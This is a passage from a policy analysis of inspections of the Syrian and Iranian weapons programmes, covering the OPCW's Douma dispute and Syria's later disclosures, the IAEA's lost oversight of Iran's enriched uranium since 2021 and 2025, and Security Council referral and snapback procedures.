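The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard, which requires more than suspicion but less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply it when deciding whether to issue arrest warrants. In remarks published by the OPCW (2020), the team's coordinator said it could reach "findings of fact only", not legal ones. The team judged that attacks of this kind would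 have needed orders from senior commanders, but it could not establish the full chain of command.

This was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, and it came three years after the attacks. Sarin from Shayrat had struck Ltamenah twice in the eleven days before the attack on Khan Shaykhun, so a finding within days might have been a warning.

### The dispute over Douma

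Attribution from outside is weaker because investigators cannot examine the scene. Inspectors did examine the scene in Douma, a suburb of Damascus, but their work still became the most disputed in the OPCW's history.

On 7 April 2018, near the end of a government siege, many people died in an apartment building in Douma. Government and Russian forces then took over the suburb. The Fact-Finding Mission arrived in Damascus on 14 April, hours after the United States, Britain and France had fired missiles at Syria in response to the attack. It entered Douma only on 21 April, after residents had buried the dead. Inspectors examined two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace above the apartments and one on a bed in another building. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas.

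Two months later somebody leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had gone to Syria during the investigation. Henderson thought people had more probably placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. If so, rebels had probably staged the scene, and the three governments had punished Syria for an attack it had not carried out. Another inspector objected that managers had changed a draft report, and that the rapid deaths and heavy foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine. WikiLeaks published more internal documents, and Russia arranged for Henderson to address members of the Security Council by video in January 2020.

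Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, responded in February 2020 by presenting the results of an outside inquiry. According to the inquiry, Henderson was not a member of the mission, neither inspector had seen all the evidence, and much of the analysis took place after the other inspector had left the organisation. Arias stood by the mission's conclusion, which drew on separate studies of the impacts by three outside experts.

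These points gave reasons to doubt the dissenters' assessment, but the inquiry was into the leaks and did not retest the engineering. The Identification Team's report of January 2023 provided a much better answer. The team considered 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, trajectory simulations and gas dispersal models. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from the one on the roof terrace had killed 43 people. It also examined the suggestion that the attack was staged and found no concrete evidence for it.

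The later investigation had more evidence than Henderson and tested more explanations, so its conclusion deserves more weight. The dissenters had a stronger case when they complained about how the OPCW handled disagreement among its staff, since outsiders learned of that disagreement only from leaks. Sceptics can also point out that the later investigation's team belonged to the OPCW, whose earlier report was in dispute.

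Nobody can now settle the matter by examining the cylinders again. Syria had kept them in its custody and moved them without the OPCW's permission. In July 2021 it reported that an air strike had destroyed them the month before.

### Suspending a member's rights

After the Ltamenah report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in Ltamenah, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this. The Conference then suspended Syria's rights to vote, hold office and sit on the Council, which the OPCW had never done to a member.

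The suspension had little practical effect on a government that was already under heavy sanctions. Three years later, Syria still had not met any of the demands. But it remained a party to the Convention, so all its obligations continued. After rebels took Damascus and President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, the OPCW told the new authorities that the change of government did not affect those obligations. Inspectors could therefore return under decisions from 2013 without a new treaty.

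### The return after December 2024

The Secretariat began sending teams back in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. The OPCW (2025) told its members that many of these were unsecured, some had been bombed, and the roads to them were unsafe. Israel had bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. The strikes may have removed a danger, but they also damaged evidence.

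By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, roughly a sixth of the total, and collected 19 samples. They interviewed people who had worked in the old programme, and Syria gave them boxes of documents to scan. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. At least four of the locations they visited might be sites that Syria should have declared.

The Syrian government's cooperation did not guarantee that evidence would stay in place. When inspectors visited the Aleppo area in January 2026, the government was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location it had reported. War in the region also forced the OPCW's staff to leave on 17 March.

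Inspectors made their biggest find after they returned, when a team discovered dozens of undeclared munitions in the north and centre of the country in May. They included rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria's ambassador said his government had by then arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported that Syria declared 42 aerial bombs from the find and that inspectors verified their destruction in August, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in the country since 2014. In early November inspectors also identified what they believed was equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

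*Syria highlights renewed international cooperation on chemical weapons* (Hadawe, 2026) reports that the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision required Syria to meet all the demands of July 2020 first, and in May the OPCW had reported that Syria still had not met any of them. In November 2025, the Conference had found a way around this requirement by letting the Council consider "any progress made", while stating that its decision set no precedent. Syria's new leaders therefore got relief while still disclosing what they knew, unlike Iraq after its 1995 disclosures.

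The wait for a fully accurate declaration might never have ended. Flatoff (2026) reported in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, did not believe one would be possible. Records, weapons and witnesses had disappeared during the war.

### Which suspicions proved right

The bombs, the rockets and the agents in the buried barrels came from places that Syria had never declared, and they confirmed the central suspicion that Assad's declaration was incomplete. The Declaration Assessment Team was right to keep its questions open for a decade, although governments that wanted the matter closed accused the OPCW of pursuing it for political reasons.

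The finds are weaker evidence of how much Syria kept. Inspectors have visited only a minority of the suspected sites and have not shown that Syria kept agents on the scale that the unresolved issues allowed for. The results so far also do not directly test the Ltamenah and Douma findings. The rockets make it harder to argue that the government had no weapons of the kind that hit Ghouta, but they cannot show who fired the ones that landed there in 2013.

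Russia has not accepted the new evidence. In June 2026 its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was rushing to assign blame and that others should check its findings. In September Russia's ambassador accused the Secretariat of dragging out the case for more than a decade, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). Russia's position is harder to maintain now that the new Syrian government has declared some of the missing weapons itself. But that government has an interest in exposing its predecessor, so the OPCW's own samples and measurements remain important.

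The OPCW regained access because the Syrian government that had refused it fell, not because the organisation had attributed attacks or suspended Syria's vote. The earlier work still helped, since inspectors returned with a list of suspected sites and detailed questions for the people who had run the programme.

### The bombed reactor at Dair Alzour

The IAEA also lost Syria's cooperation. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Dair Alzour that it said was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syria denied this and cleared the site. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused further access. The inspectors found man-made uranium particles, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The IAEA's Board found Syria non-compliant by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and referred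 it to the Security Council, which took no action.

Assad let the IAEA take new samples in 2024 at three locations connected with the site. At one of them, inspectors found processed natural uranium, some of it consistent with an early stage of making fuel (Arms Control Today, 2025). The new government then promised unrestricted access. In a letter of 17 July 2026, it told the agency that it had found undeclared nuclear material (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

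The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reported that the material included about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it already in fuel rods. The agency also established that Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself. On 9 September 2026 the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer non-compliant. Satellite images and a few particles had been enough to identify the reactor 15 years earlier, but the agency could not account for the fuel until a Syrian government told it where to look.

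## Losing track of declared material: Iran since 2021

In Iran, the IAEA has lost track of uranium that its own inspectors had measured, whereas Syria had never declared the uranium that turned up there in 2026. The agency lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, but of the enriched uranium only when Israel attacked in June 2025.

| Period | Centrifuge workshops | Enriched uranium at the main sites | Undamaged facilities |
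|---|---|---|---|
| Until February 2021 | IAEA cameras, with recordings available | Inspectors measured it | Open |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Cameras ran, but Iran kept the recordings | Inspectors measured it | Open |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | No recordings available | Inspectors measured it | Open |
| Late August 2025 to February 2026 | No access | No access | Iran gradually opened 12 of 13 |
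| Since 28 February 2026 | No access | No access | Bushehr power plant only |

### Recordings that inspectors could not watch

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted much more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. It applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, and let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made rotors and bellows, key parts of a centrifuge. Ordinary safeguards do not routinely cover such workshops, because they hold no nuclear material. The United States later left the deal and restored sanctions. After assassins killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law that required the government to end the extra monitoring unless Iran got sanctions relief. The government ended it on 23 February 2021.

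Two days earlier, Grossi had negotiated a stopgap in Tehran. The IAEA's cameras would go on recording for up to three months, but Iran would keep the recordings. It would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions, and otherwise erase them. The two sides extended the deal by a month, until 24 June 2021, and then had no agreement for most of the summer. In September Iran agreed to let inspectors service the cameras and insert new memory cards, while the full cards stayed in Iran under both sides' seals. Western governments responded by dropping a planned Board resolution against Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*.

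The arrangement preserved the camera recordings but gave the IAEA no information in the meantime. If the nuclear deal had come back into force, inspectors could have gone through the footage, counted the rotors that left each workshop and filled in the missing months. Each month of footage gave Iran a more valuable bargaining chip, while the IAEA bore the risk that a memory card might go missing.

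In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. The attack destroyed one of the four cameras there, and the IAEA never recovered that camera's recordings. Iran removed all four cameras and did not agree to replacements until December. Even complete footage from every other workshop could not have shown what Karaj made in the meantime.

In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran took down 27 cameras. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency would be unable to reconstruct the record. In 2023 Iran let the agency install some cameras at workshops in Isfahan, but again withheld the data. The nuclear deal never came back into force, and the agency never saw the stored recordings. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could give no information on how many centrifuges Iran has, because since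 February 2021 it had had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests them.

In September 2023, Iran refused to accept some of the agency's inspectors, removing about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country. Inspectors have to know a plant well to notice changes to its piping. In January 2023, for example, inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling the agency. Samples taken there contained particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations.

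### What the agency knew on the eve of the attacks

Despite these losses, the IAEA's account of Iran's enriched uranium remained good until the attacks. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which 9,040.5 kg was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use. The most important part was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records.

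The IAEA's figures are for the weight of uranium, so the amount of uranium-235 depends on the enrichment:

uranium-235 ≤ 440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

These are upper limits, because "up to 60%" includes material slightly below that level. The same calculation for the rest of the hexafluoride shows why governments worry mostly about this part of the stock.

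| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 0.5 (1.5 if all of it is at 20%) |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |

The 5% material contains more uranium-235 than the 60% material, but it counts for less because the IAEA's significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 below 20% enrichment, instead of 25 kg. It would also need considerably more enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb. Enriching all of the 60% material to 90% would take only about 560 kg SWU and yield roughly 250 kg of uranium, if the operators accepted waste at 20%. Making the same amount from natural uranium would take nearly 50,000 kg SWU, so Iran had already done about 99% of the enrichment work.

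A single cascade with the capacity that Hecker's hosts described in North Korea in 2010 could produce the first significant quantity in under three weeks and finish the whole stock in about five months. These ideal figures leave out losses and the time needed to set up the machines, but they show why inspectors would care about a hidden hall with only one or two cascades.

The stock is also easy to move. As uranium hexafluoride, it weighs about 650 kg and fits in 16 or more small cylinders, depending on their size and how full they are. One standard American cylinder for highly enriched uranium holds about 25 kg of the compound, so 27 would be enough.

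The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium about once a month. By 5 December 2026, it had been unable to do so in Iran for 540 days. At the end of July 2025, when the gap was under seven weeks, the agency was already telling Iran that the check was overdue. The gap is now more than 25 times the longest time the agency assumes a state would need to convert unirradiated compounds of highly enriched uranium into bomb parts. This does not mean that Iran has made such parts. The standard conversion time may be too short for Iran today because the attacks damaged its conversion plant, among others, but the agency cannot check what equipment Iran has left.

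### From one war to the next

On the day Israel attacked, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility (IAEA, 2025). The exchange did not make clear whether Iran was moving the cylinders, had already moved them, or meant only to seal the tunnels where they were stored.

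The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. By then the agency had stopped its inspections, and within days it decided to evacuate its inspectors. Iran's law suspending cooperation followed on 2 July.

Over the summer Grossi proposed that inspectors resume ordinary visits, with advance notice, to the undamaged facilities. For the bombed ones, Iran would first send a special report on its enriched uranium and updated design information for the buildings. The two sides would then discuss how inspectors could enter safely. Inspectors returned to Bushehr, Iran's only operating nuclear power plant, at the end of August.

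Grossi and Araghchi agreed on these procedures in writing in Cairo on 9 September 2025. The agreement covered notices, inspections and reports for all of Iran's declared facilities, and took some of Iran's security concerns into account. Araghchi said at once that any hostile act, including the return of UN sanctions, would void it, and the sanctions returned less than three weeks later.

Some access improved after the Cairo agreement. In October and November inspectors made three visits to the facilities at Bushehr and seven to four others in Tehran. On 19 November Grossi told the Board that inspectors were "back in the Islamic Republic of Iran" (IAEA, 2025). It is hard to credit the agreement with this, because Iran was already obliged to allow inspectors into those buildings. The agency had also reported a week before Grossi's statement that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement,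 according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The special report that the agreement was meant to produce never arrived.

Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, after the Board demanded full reporting, but it kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites. They visited a waste store at Karaj as late as 15 February 2026, and by the end of that month the unfinished Karun power plant was the only undamaged facility they had not entered. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, the agency stopped work a second time. Since then Iran has let inspectors only into Bushehr. It has therefore closed buildings it was willing to open during the winter, including a research reactor in Tehran that runs on fuel enriched to 20%.

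### What the agency does now

Inspectors visited Bushehr on 1–3 June 2026 and again on 12–15 September. The working reactor there uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). These visits keep the plant's records current and preserve a working relationship with Iranian officials, but they provide no evidence about the uranium enriched to 60%.

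The IAEA relies on satellite images to monitor the material, mainly images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% before the attacks. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen vehicles driving regularly around the entrance, and asked to check the uranium inside. Iran replied only that attackers had hit the complex. In March, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said it believed that a significant amount of the 60% enriched uranium was there.

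This is probably the best available estimate, but it is based on where the uranium used to be and on the traffic visible in satellite images. A truck at a tunnel entrance might be carrying uranium cylinders or cement for repairs. The agency has also seen activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm the purpose from satellite images. Cylinders stored in a tunnel give no sign comparable to the warm water that North Korea's reactors release when they run.

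The agency also keeps asking for the special report, which Iran's safeguards agreement requires "without delay" after an unusual incident that may have caused the loss of nuclear material. Grossi has treated the report as the first step because inspectors need a declaration to check. If Iran reported, for example, that it had buried 20 cylinders in one tunnel and lost seven in another, inspectors could plan a visit to verify those figures.

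On 29 January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran supplied neither for the bombed facilities, and the agency has declined to draw that conclusion for 2025. In November 2026, the agency reported that it was still "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

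The agency can no longer assure governments, as it could in earlier years, that Iran has not diverted declared material. It has not found that Iran diverted the uranium, and its wording would be the same if every cylinder were still where inspectors last saw it. Governments that want to act on the missing uranium have to decide for themselves how likely diversion is, as they did with the gaps in Iraq's accounts.

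### A declared plant at an unknown location

Iran has four declared enrichment plants, and the IAEA does not know where one of them is. On 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran non-compliant, Iran notified the agency of a new plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to go the next day but cancelled when the bombing began.

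The agency would normally have known the location long before, because a rule called modified Code 3.1 requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older version let a state wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the modified version in February 2021, although the agency holds that Iran is still legally bound by it. Iran could therefore build a plant for years before declaring it, and it declared this one the day before the war began.

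Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, which slightly narrows down where it could be. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, but that a senior diplomat said its location and condition were still unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places the planned plant in the tunnels. If so, Iran may have a place to install centrifuges close to its most highly enriched uranium. But the plant may just as well be a wrecked or empty hall, since Iran has never said whether it contains centrifuges or nuclear material.

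In a September statement, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran had not even provided the plant's location. By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant. This concern is reasonable, because although fear of another attack might justify limits on visiting a damaged tunnel, the agency had also offered to start by examining the design in a Tehran office.

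### How inspectors could rebuild a baseline

A new baseline would be a fresh set of measurements from which inspectors could resume their records. They would begin with the special report, in which Iran should state where each cylinder is now, which ones it moved, and which it believes the attacks destroyed. Inspectors would compare the report with their own records from before 13 June 2025. They would also use transport logs, guards' records and interviews with the people who moved the cylinders to help check Iran's account of the months in between.

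Inspectors would then look for the cylinders and check the markings, weight and enrichment of each one against the old records, even if the seal looked intact. If they found every cylinder with the right contents, the long gap would hardly matter for that uranium, because nobody could have diverted material that was still there. They would need to do the same for the 5% and 20% stocks, because Iran could in principle have used some of that uranium to make more highly enriched material elsewhere.

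Broken cylinders are much harder to account for. Uranium hexafluoride is solid at room temperature, but it reacts with moisture in the air to form another uranium compound and a corrosive, poisonous gas. A cylinder that burst in a tunnel would leave uranium spread through rubble, dust and perhaps water. Inspectors could take samples to confirm the enrichment, but they could only roughly estimate the total amount of uranium.

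Suppose inspectors recovered four-fifths of the 60% stock in good condition and Iran said the rest was in the debris. The remaining fifth would contain up to 53 kg of uranium-235. If inspectors could measure it only to within 50% either way, the error would be about 26 kg, which is more than one significant quantity. They would be unable to account for a bomb's worth of material even if Iran were telling the truth. Iraq faced a similar problem after it secretly destroyed its own weapons, though in Iran other governments caused the destruction.

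The centrifuge count is the weakest part of any new baseline. Inspectors could count the machines that Iran showed them and try to count the wrecks at Natanz and Fordow. They could ask for factory records, purchase records for special steel and carbon fibre, and the recordings from 2021 and 2022 if Iran still has them. They might use these to calculate the largest number of machines Iran could have built. But they would have no unbroken record to check that number against, and the IAEA had judged even before the attacks that it could not restore its knowledge of centrifuge production.

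Inspectors can investigate a missing cylinder because it has an entry in their records, but they would have no record of a centrifuge that Iran built in 2023 and put in a warehouse. To find one, they would need access to places that Iran has not declared as nuclear facilities. The Additional Protocol would provide that access, but Iran has not applied it since February 2021. The Institute for Science and International Security considers a tunnel complex near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain, a possible site for rebuilding centrifuge work.

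### Iran's reasons and the replies

Iran's first argument is that it did not initiate the halt in inspections. Iran's *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), circulated before the Board's vote in June 2026, quotes the IAEA's account that the agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff for safety. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, has since argued that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

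This explanation holds for June 2025 and again for 28 February 2026, but not for the months since, when inspectors have been ready to return and Iran has refused them. The four Western governments told the Board in November 2026 that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites, and accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The United States, however, is not neutral about the danger, because it bombed the sites itself.

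Iran's second argument is that it could be attacked again. In a letter that month it cited "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president against its nuclear facilities. This argument is much harder to dismiss, since the attack of 28 February came two days after American-Iranian talks in Geneva that Grossi had attended. The agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", but maintains that Iran has a legal duty to grant access. Grossi repeated this to the Security Council in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

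The third argument is that information from inspections might help the attackers. In an April letter to the UN, Araghchi (2026) protested that Grossi had disclosed sensitive safeguards information in interviews the month before. When the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran also objected and asked the IAEA to keep its work confidential. In November, Iran told member states that it had no "solid guarantee" that the United States, a Board member, would not use inspection results for further attacks.

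In Iraq, American officials confirmed that their government had gathered intelligence through UNSCOM. Iran's evidence against the IAEA is weaker. It can point to Grossi's public statements and to the agency's routine reports to governments, including the United States and Israel, which bombed it, but neither proves that inspectors gave anyone targets. American and Israeli intelligence had also found many targets without the agency's interviews of March 2026.

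The Board has nevertheless strengthened Iran's argument. In a November 2025 resolution, it told Grossi to include the "locations" of Iran's uranium stockpile in regular reports to the Board and the Security Council. A government that feared an air strike would not want that information in a report its attacker would receive. The agency could reduce the risk by verifying the uranium without reporting which tunnel held which cylinder. It could also start with material whose location is already known, or let Iran bring cylinders to an agreed place for measurement. Each of these options would require the Board to accept less detail than it asked for.

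Iran's security argument applies best to the 60% uranium. It applies poorly to the undamaged research sites that Iran opened before February 2026, and hardly at all to an account of uranium that Iran believes the attacks destroyed. Keeping everything secret may also make another attack more likely, because governments that cannot rule out a secret move towards a bomb have a stronger argument for attacking.

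Iranian officials also want the agency to condemn the attacks. Kazem Gharibabadi, one of those officials, complained that Grossi "never condemned these attacks", Dawn reported in June. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. He also cited resolutions in which the IAEA's member states called an armed attack on peaceful facilities a violation of the UN Charter. Iran wants him to apply that principle to the United States and Israel by name. Its complaint about uneven treatment has some merit, but a condemnation would not make the cylinders safer from bombs, so the demand fits poorly with Iran's claim that it is keeping inspectors out for security.

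### The dispute over when inspectors return

In mid-June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of broad agreements in principle to end the war. On 24 June Grossi said inspections would go ahead and the agency was working on the arrangements, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The visit to Bushehr in September was the only inspection in Iran over the following quarter. By November the US-Iranian talks were deadlocked and there was speculation about new strikes.

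The IAEA and Iran disagree about what should happen first. The IAEA wants inspectors back now. It argues that the safeguards agreement never stopped applying and that inspections would support a wider settlement. Iran wants the danger removed first, but it has described this condition in different ways, so it is difficult to know what would be enough. In February 2026 it asked for an end to the threats. In early November it said that talks on monitoring could not proceed until others had addressed the "root causes" of the situation, and it reaffirmed its commitment to full safeguards once conditions allowed.

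In the report of 13 November, his latest proposal, Grossi suggests "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return without requiring normal safeguards from the first day. This moves some way towards Iran's position, as the Cairo agreement did. Whether it would work better than that agreement depends partly on whether the United States would refrain from attacking during the process, which the agency cannot promise.

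On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of bombed facilities while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reported that Eslami did not object in principle to letting inspectors back into every Iranian nuclear site. In early December inspectors still had access only to Bushehr.

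## Referral, sanctions and force as answers to lost access

When a state shuts inspectors out, the IAEA's Statute sets out how the agency should respond. The Board finds the state non-compliant and reports it to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. Governments that hope to get inspectors back this way are relying on four premises:

1. The Board promptly recognises the denial of access as a violation.
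2. The Board refers the case to the Security Council.
3. The Council acts.
4. The cost persuades the state to restore access.

All four steps have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the sequence would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The delays also add up. Turning highly enriched uranium into bomb parts may take only weeks, so a process that takes months can punish a state for doing it but is too slow to stop it.

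### From refusal to referral

| Case | Refusal or breach | Finding | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Refused a special inspection that the IAEA requested on 9 February 1993 | 1 April 1993 | Same day |
| North Korea, 2002–03 | Began cutting seals on 21 December 2002 | 12 February 2003 | Same day |
| Iran, 2003–06 | IAEA reported years of concealment in November 2003 | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 |
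| Iran, 2019–26 | Failed to cooperate over undeclared sites from 2019 | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 |

The Board took 51 days to refer North Korea in 1993 and 53 days in 2003. Both violations were easy to describe because North Korea had refused a specific request in the first case and disabled the agency's equipment in the second. Iran was a harder case because it kept admitting inspectors to its declared plants while giving poor answers about other places, so no single day marked a clear end to its cooperation.

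The Board also had a reason to wait in 2003, when Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and a referral might have ended the talks. The delay brought some access, since Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003. According to the IAEA, Iran stopped in February 2006, the month the Board referred it.

In June 2025 the Board again separated the finding from the referral. In its resolution, published by the IAEA, the Board said it would address the "timing and content" of its report to the Council later. The Statute requires such a report but sets no deadline. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement by the four Western sponsors of the eventual referral, lists five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 at which the Board left the referral pending. The Board made the referral 454 days after the finding.

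| Date | What the Board did about Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found it non-compliant | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Referred it | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found it non-compliant | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded full reports on its uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated the finding and held a referral in reserve | 21 | 3 | 10 |
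| 9 September 2026 | Referred it | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The June 2026 resolution shows how slowly the Board recognised the new refusal. By then Iran had kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium for most of a year. The Board treated this as part of Iran's "continued failure to remedy" the older violations rather than making a separate finding, and said it stood ready to take further action, including a report to the Council (the IAEA published the text). This had a legal advantage, because the older finding concerned conduct before the attacks on Iran. It also meant the Board never directly ruled on Iran's main argument, that the attacks had made inspections impossible.

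Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued against the referral, saying that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible" and that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kazem Gharibabadi, the deputy foreign minister, accused the Western governments of attacking the sites and then using the disruption as a pretext. This complaint is fair when applied to the sponsors' more recent grievances, but it does not rebut the finding of non-compliance, because the Board adopted that finding the day before the first attack.

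The sponsors also overstated their case when they said that the Board's patience had never led to better cooperation. Iran reopened nearly all of its undamaged facilities to inspectors between the autumn of 2025 and February 2026, while the Board was holding back its referral. The stronger argument for acting in September was that Iran had allowed no inspections in the previous reporting period. Inspectors visited Bushehr three days after the vote, but nothing suggests that the referral was the reason, and the bombed sites stayed closed.

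### The veto and the monitoring panels

A Security Council resolution on sanctions needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Russia and China both voted for the Board's referral of Iran in 2006. The Council then ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and when Iran refused, imposed sanctions that December. In 2026 both countries voted against a new referral and said in a joint statement with Iran that it lacked a legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

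The referral therefore gave the Council little new power to act. The IAEA board asked Grossi to send the Council the resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), but the Council was already receiving his reports. When the Council met on 27 October, Grossi again asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor described the referral as largely symbolic because of the two vetoes.

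North Korea's case shows that agreement on a referral does not guarantee action either. After the 1993 referral, the Council passed a resolution urging North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but imposed no sanctions. After the referral in February 2003, it passed no resolution on the subject for more than three years. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

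The Council's later sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so Russia and China cannot remove them without American, British and French consent. But the panel of experts, which the Council created in 2009 to investigate and report violations, needed a new mandate every year, so any permanent member could end it with a veto. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to come up for regular renewal. The panel had also been reporting on North Korean arms shipments to Russia.

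In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the UN panel's work. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish its findings without Russian or Chinese agreement, which the UN panel could not always do. But the panel included experts from both countries and had a mandate from the whole Council, so governments that ignored its findings could less easily call them partisan. The team also cannot oblige states to answer its questions about sanctions evasion.

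Russia and China also vetoed a US draft to renew the mandate of a sanctions panel on Iran on 17 September 2026. The draft won 11 votes, with two abstentions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The two countries then had to defend the veto in the General Assembly, which has debated every veto since 2022. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains, and China used the debate to blame the United States for leaving the 2015 deal and attacking Iran during negotiations.

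### How snapback reversed the vote

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal expected this problem. They wanted to lift the UN sanctions on Iran but feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore arranged the vote so that a veto would help the governments that wanted sanctions:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by another.
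2. A 30-day period begins. If no member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. To pass, that resolution needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If the Council has not adopted it when the 30 days end, the old sanctions resolutions come back into force.

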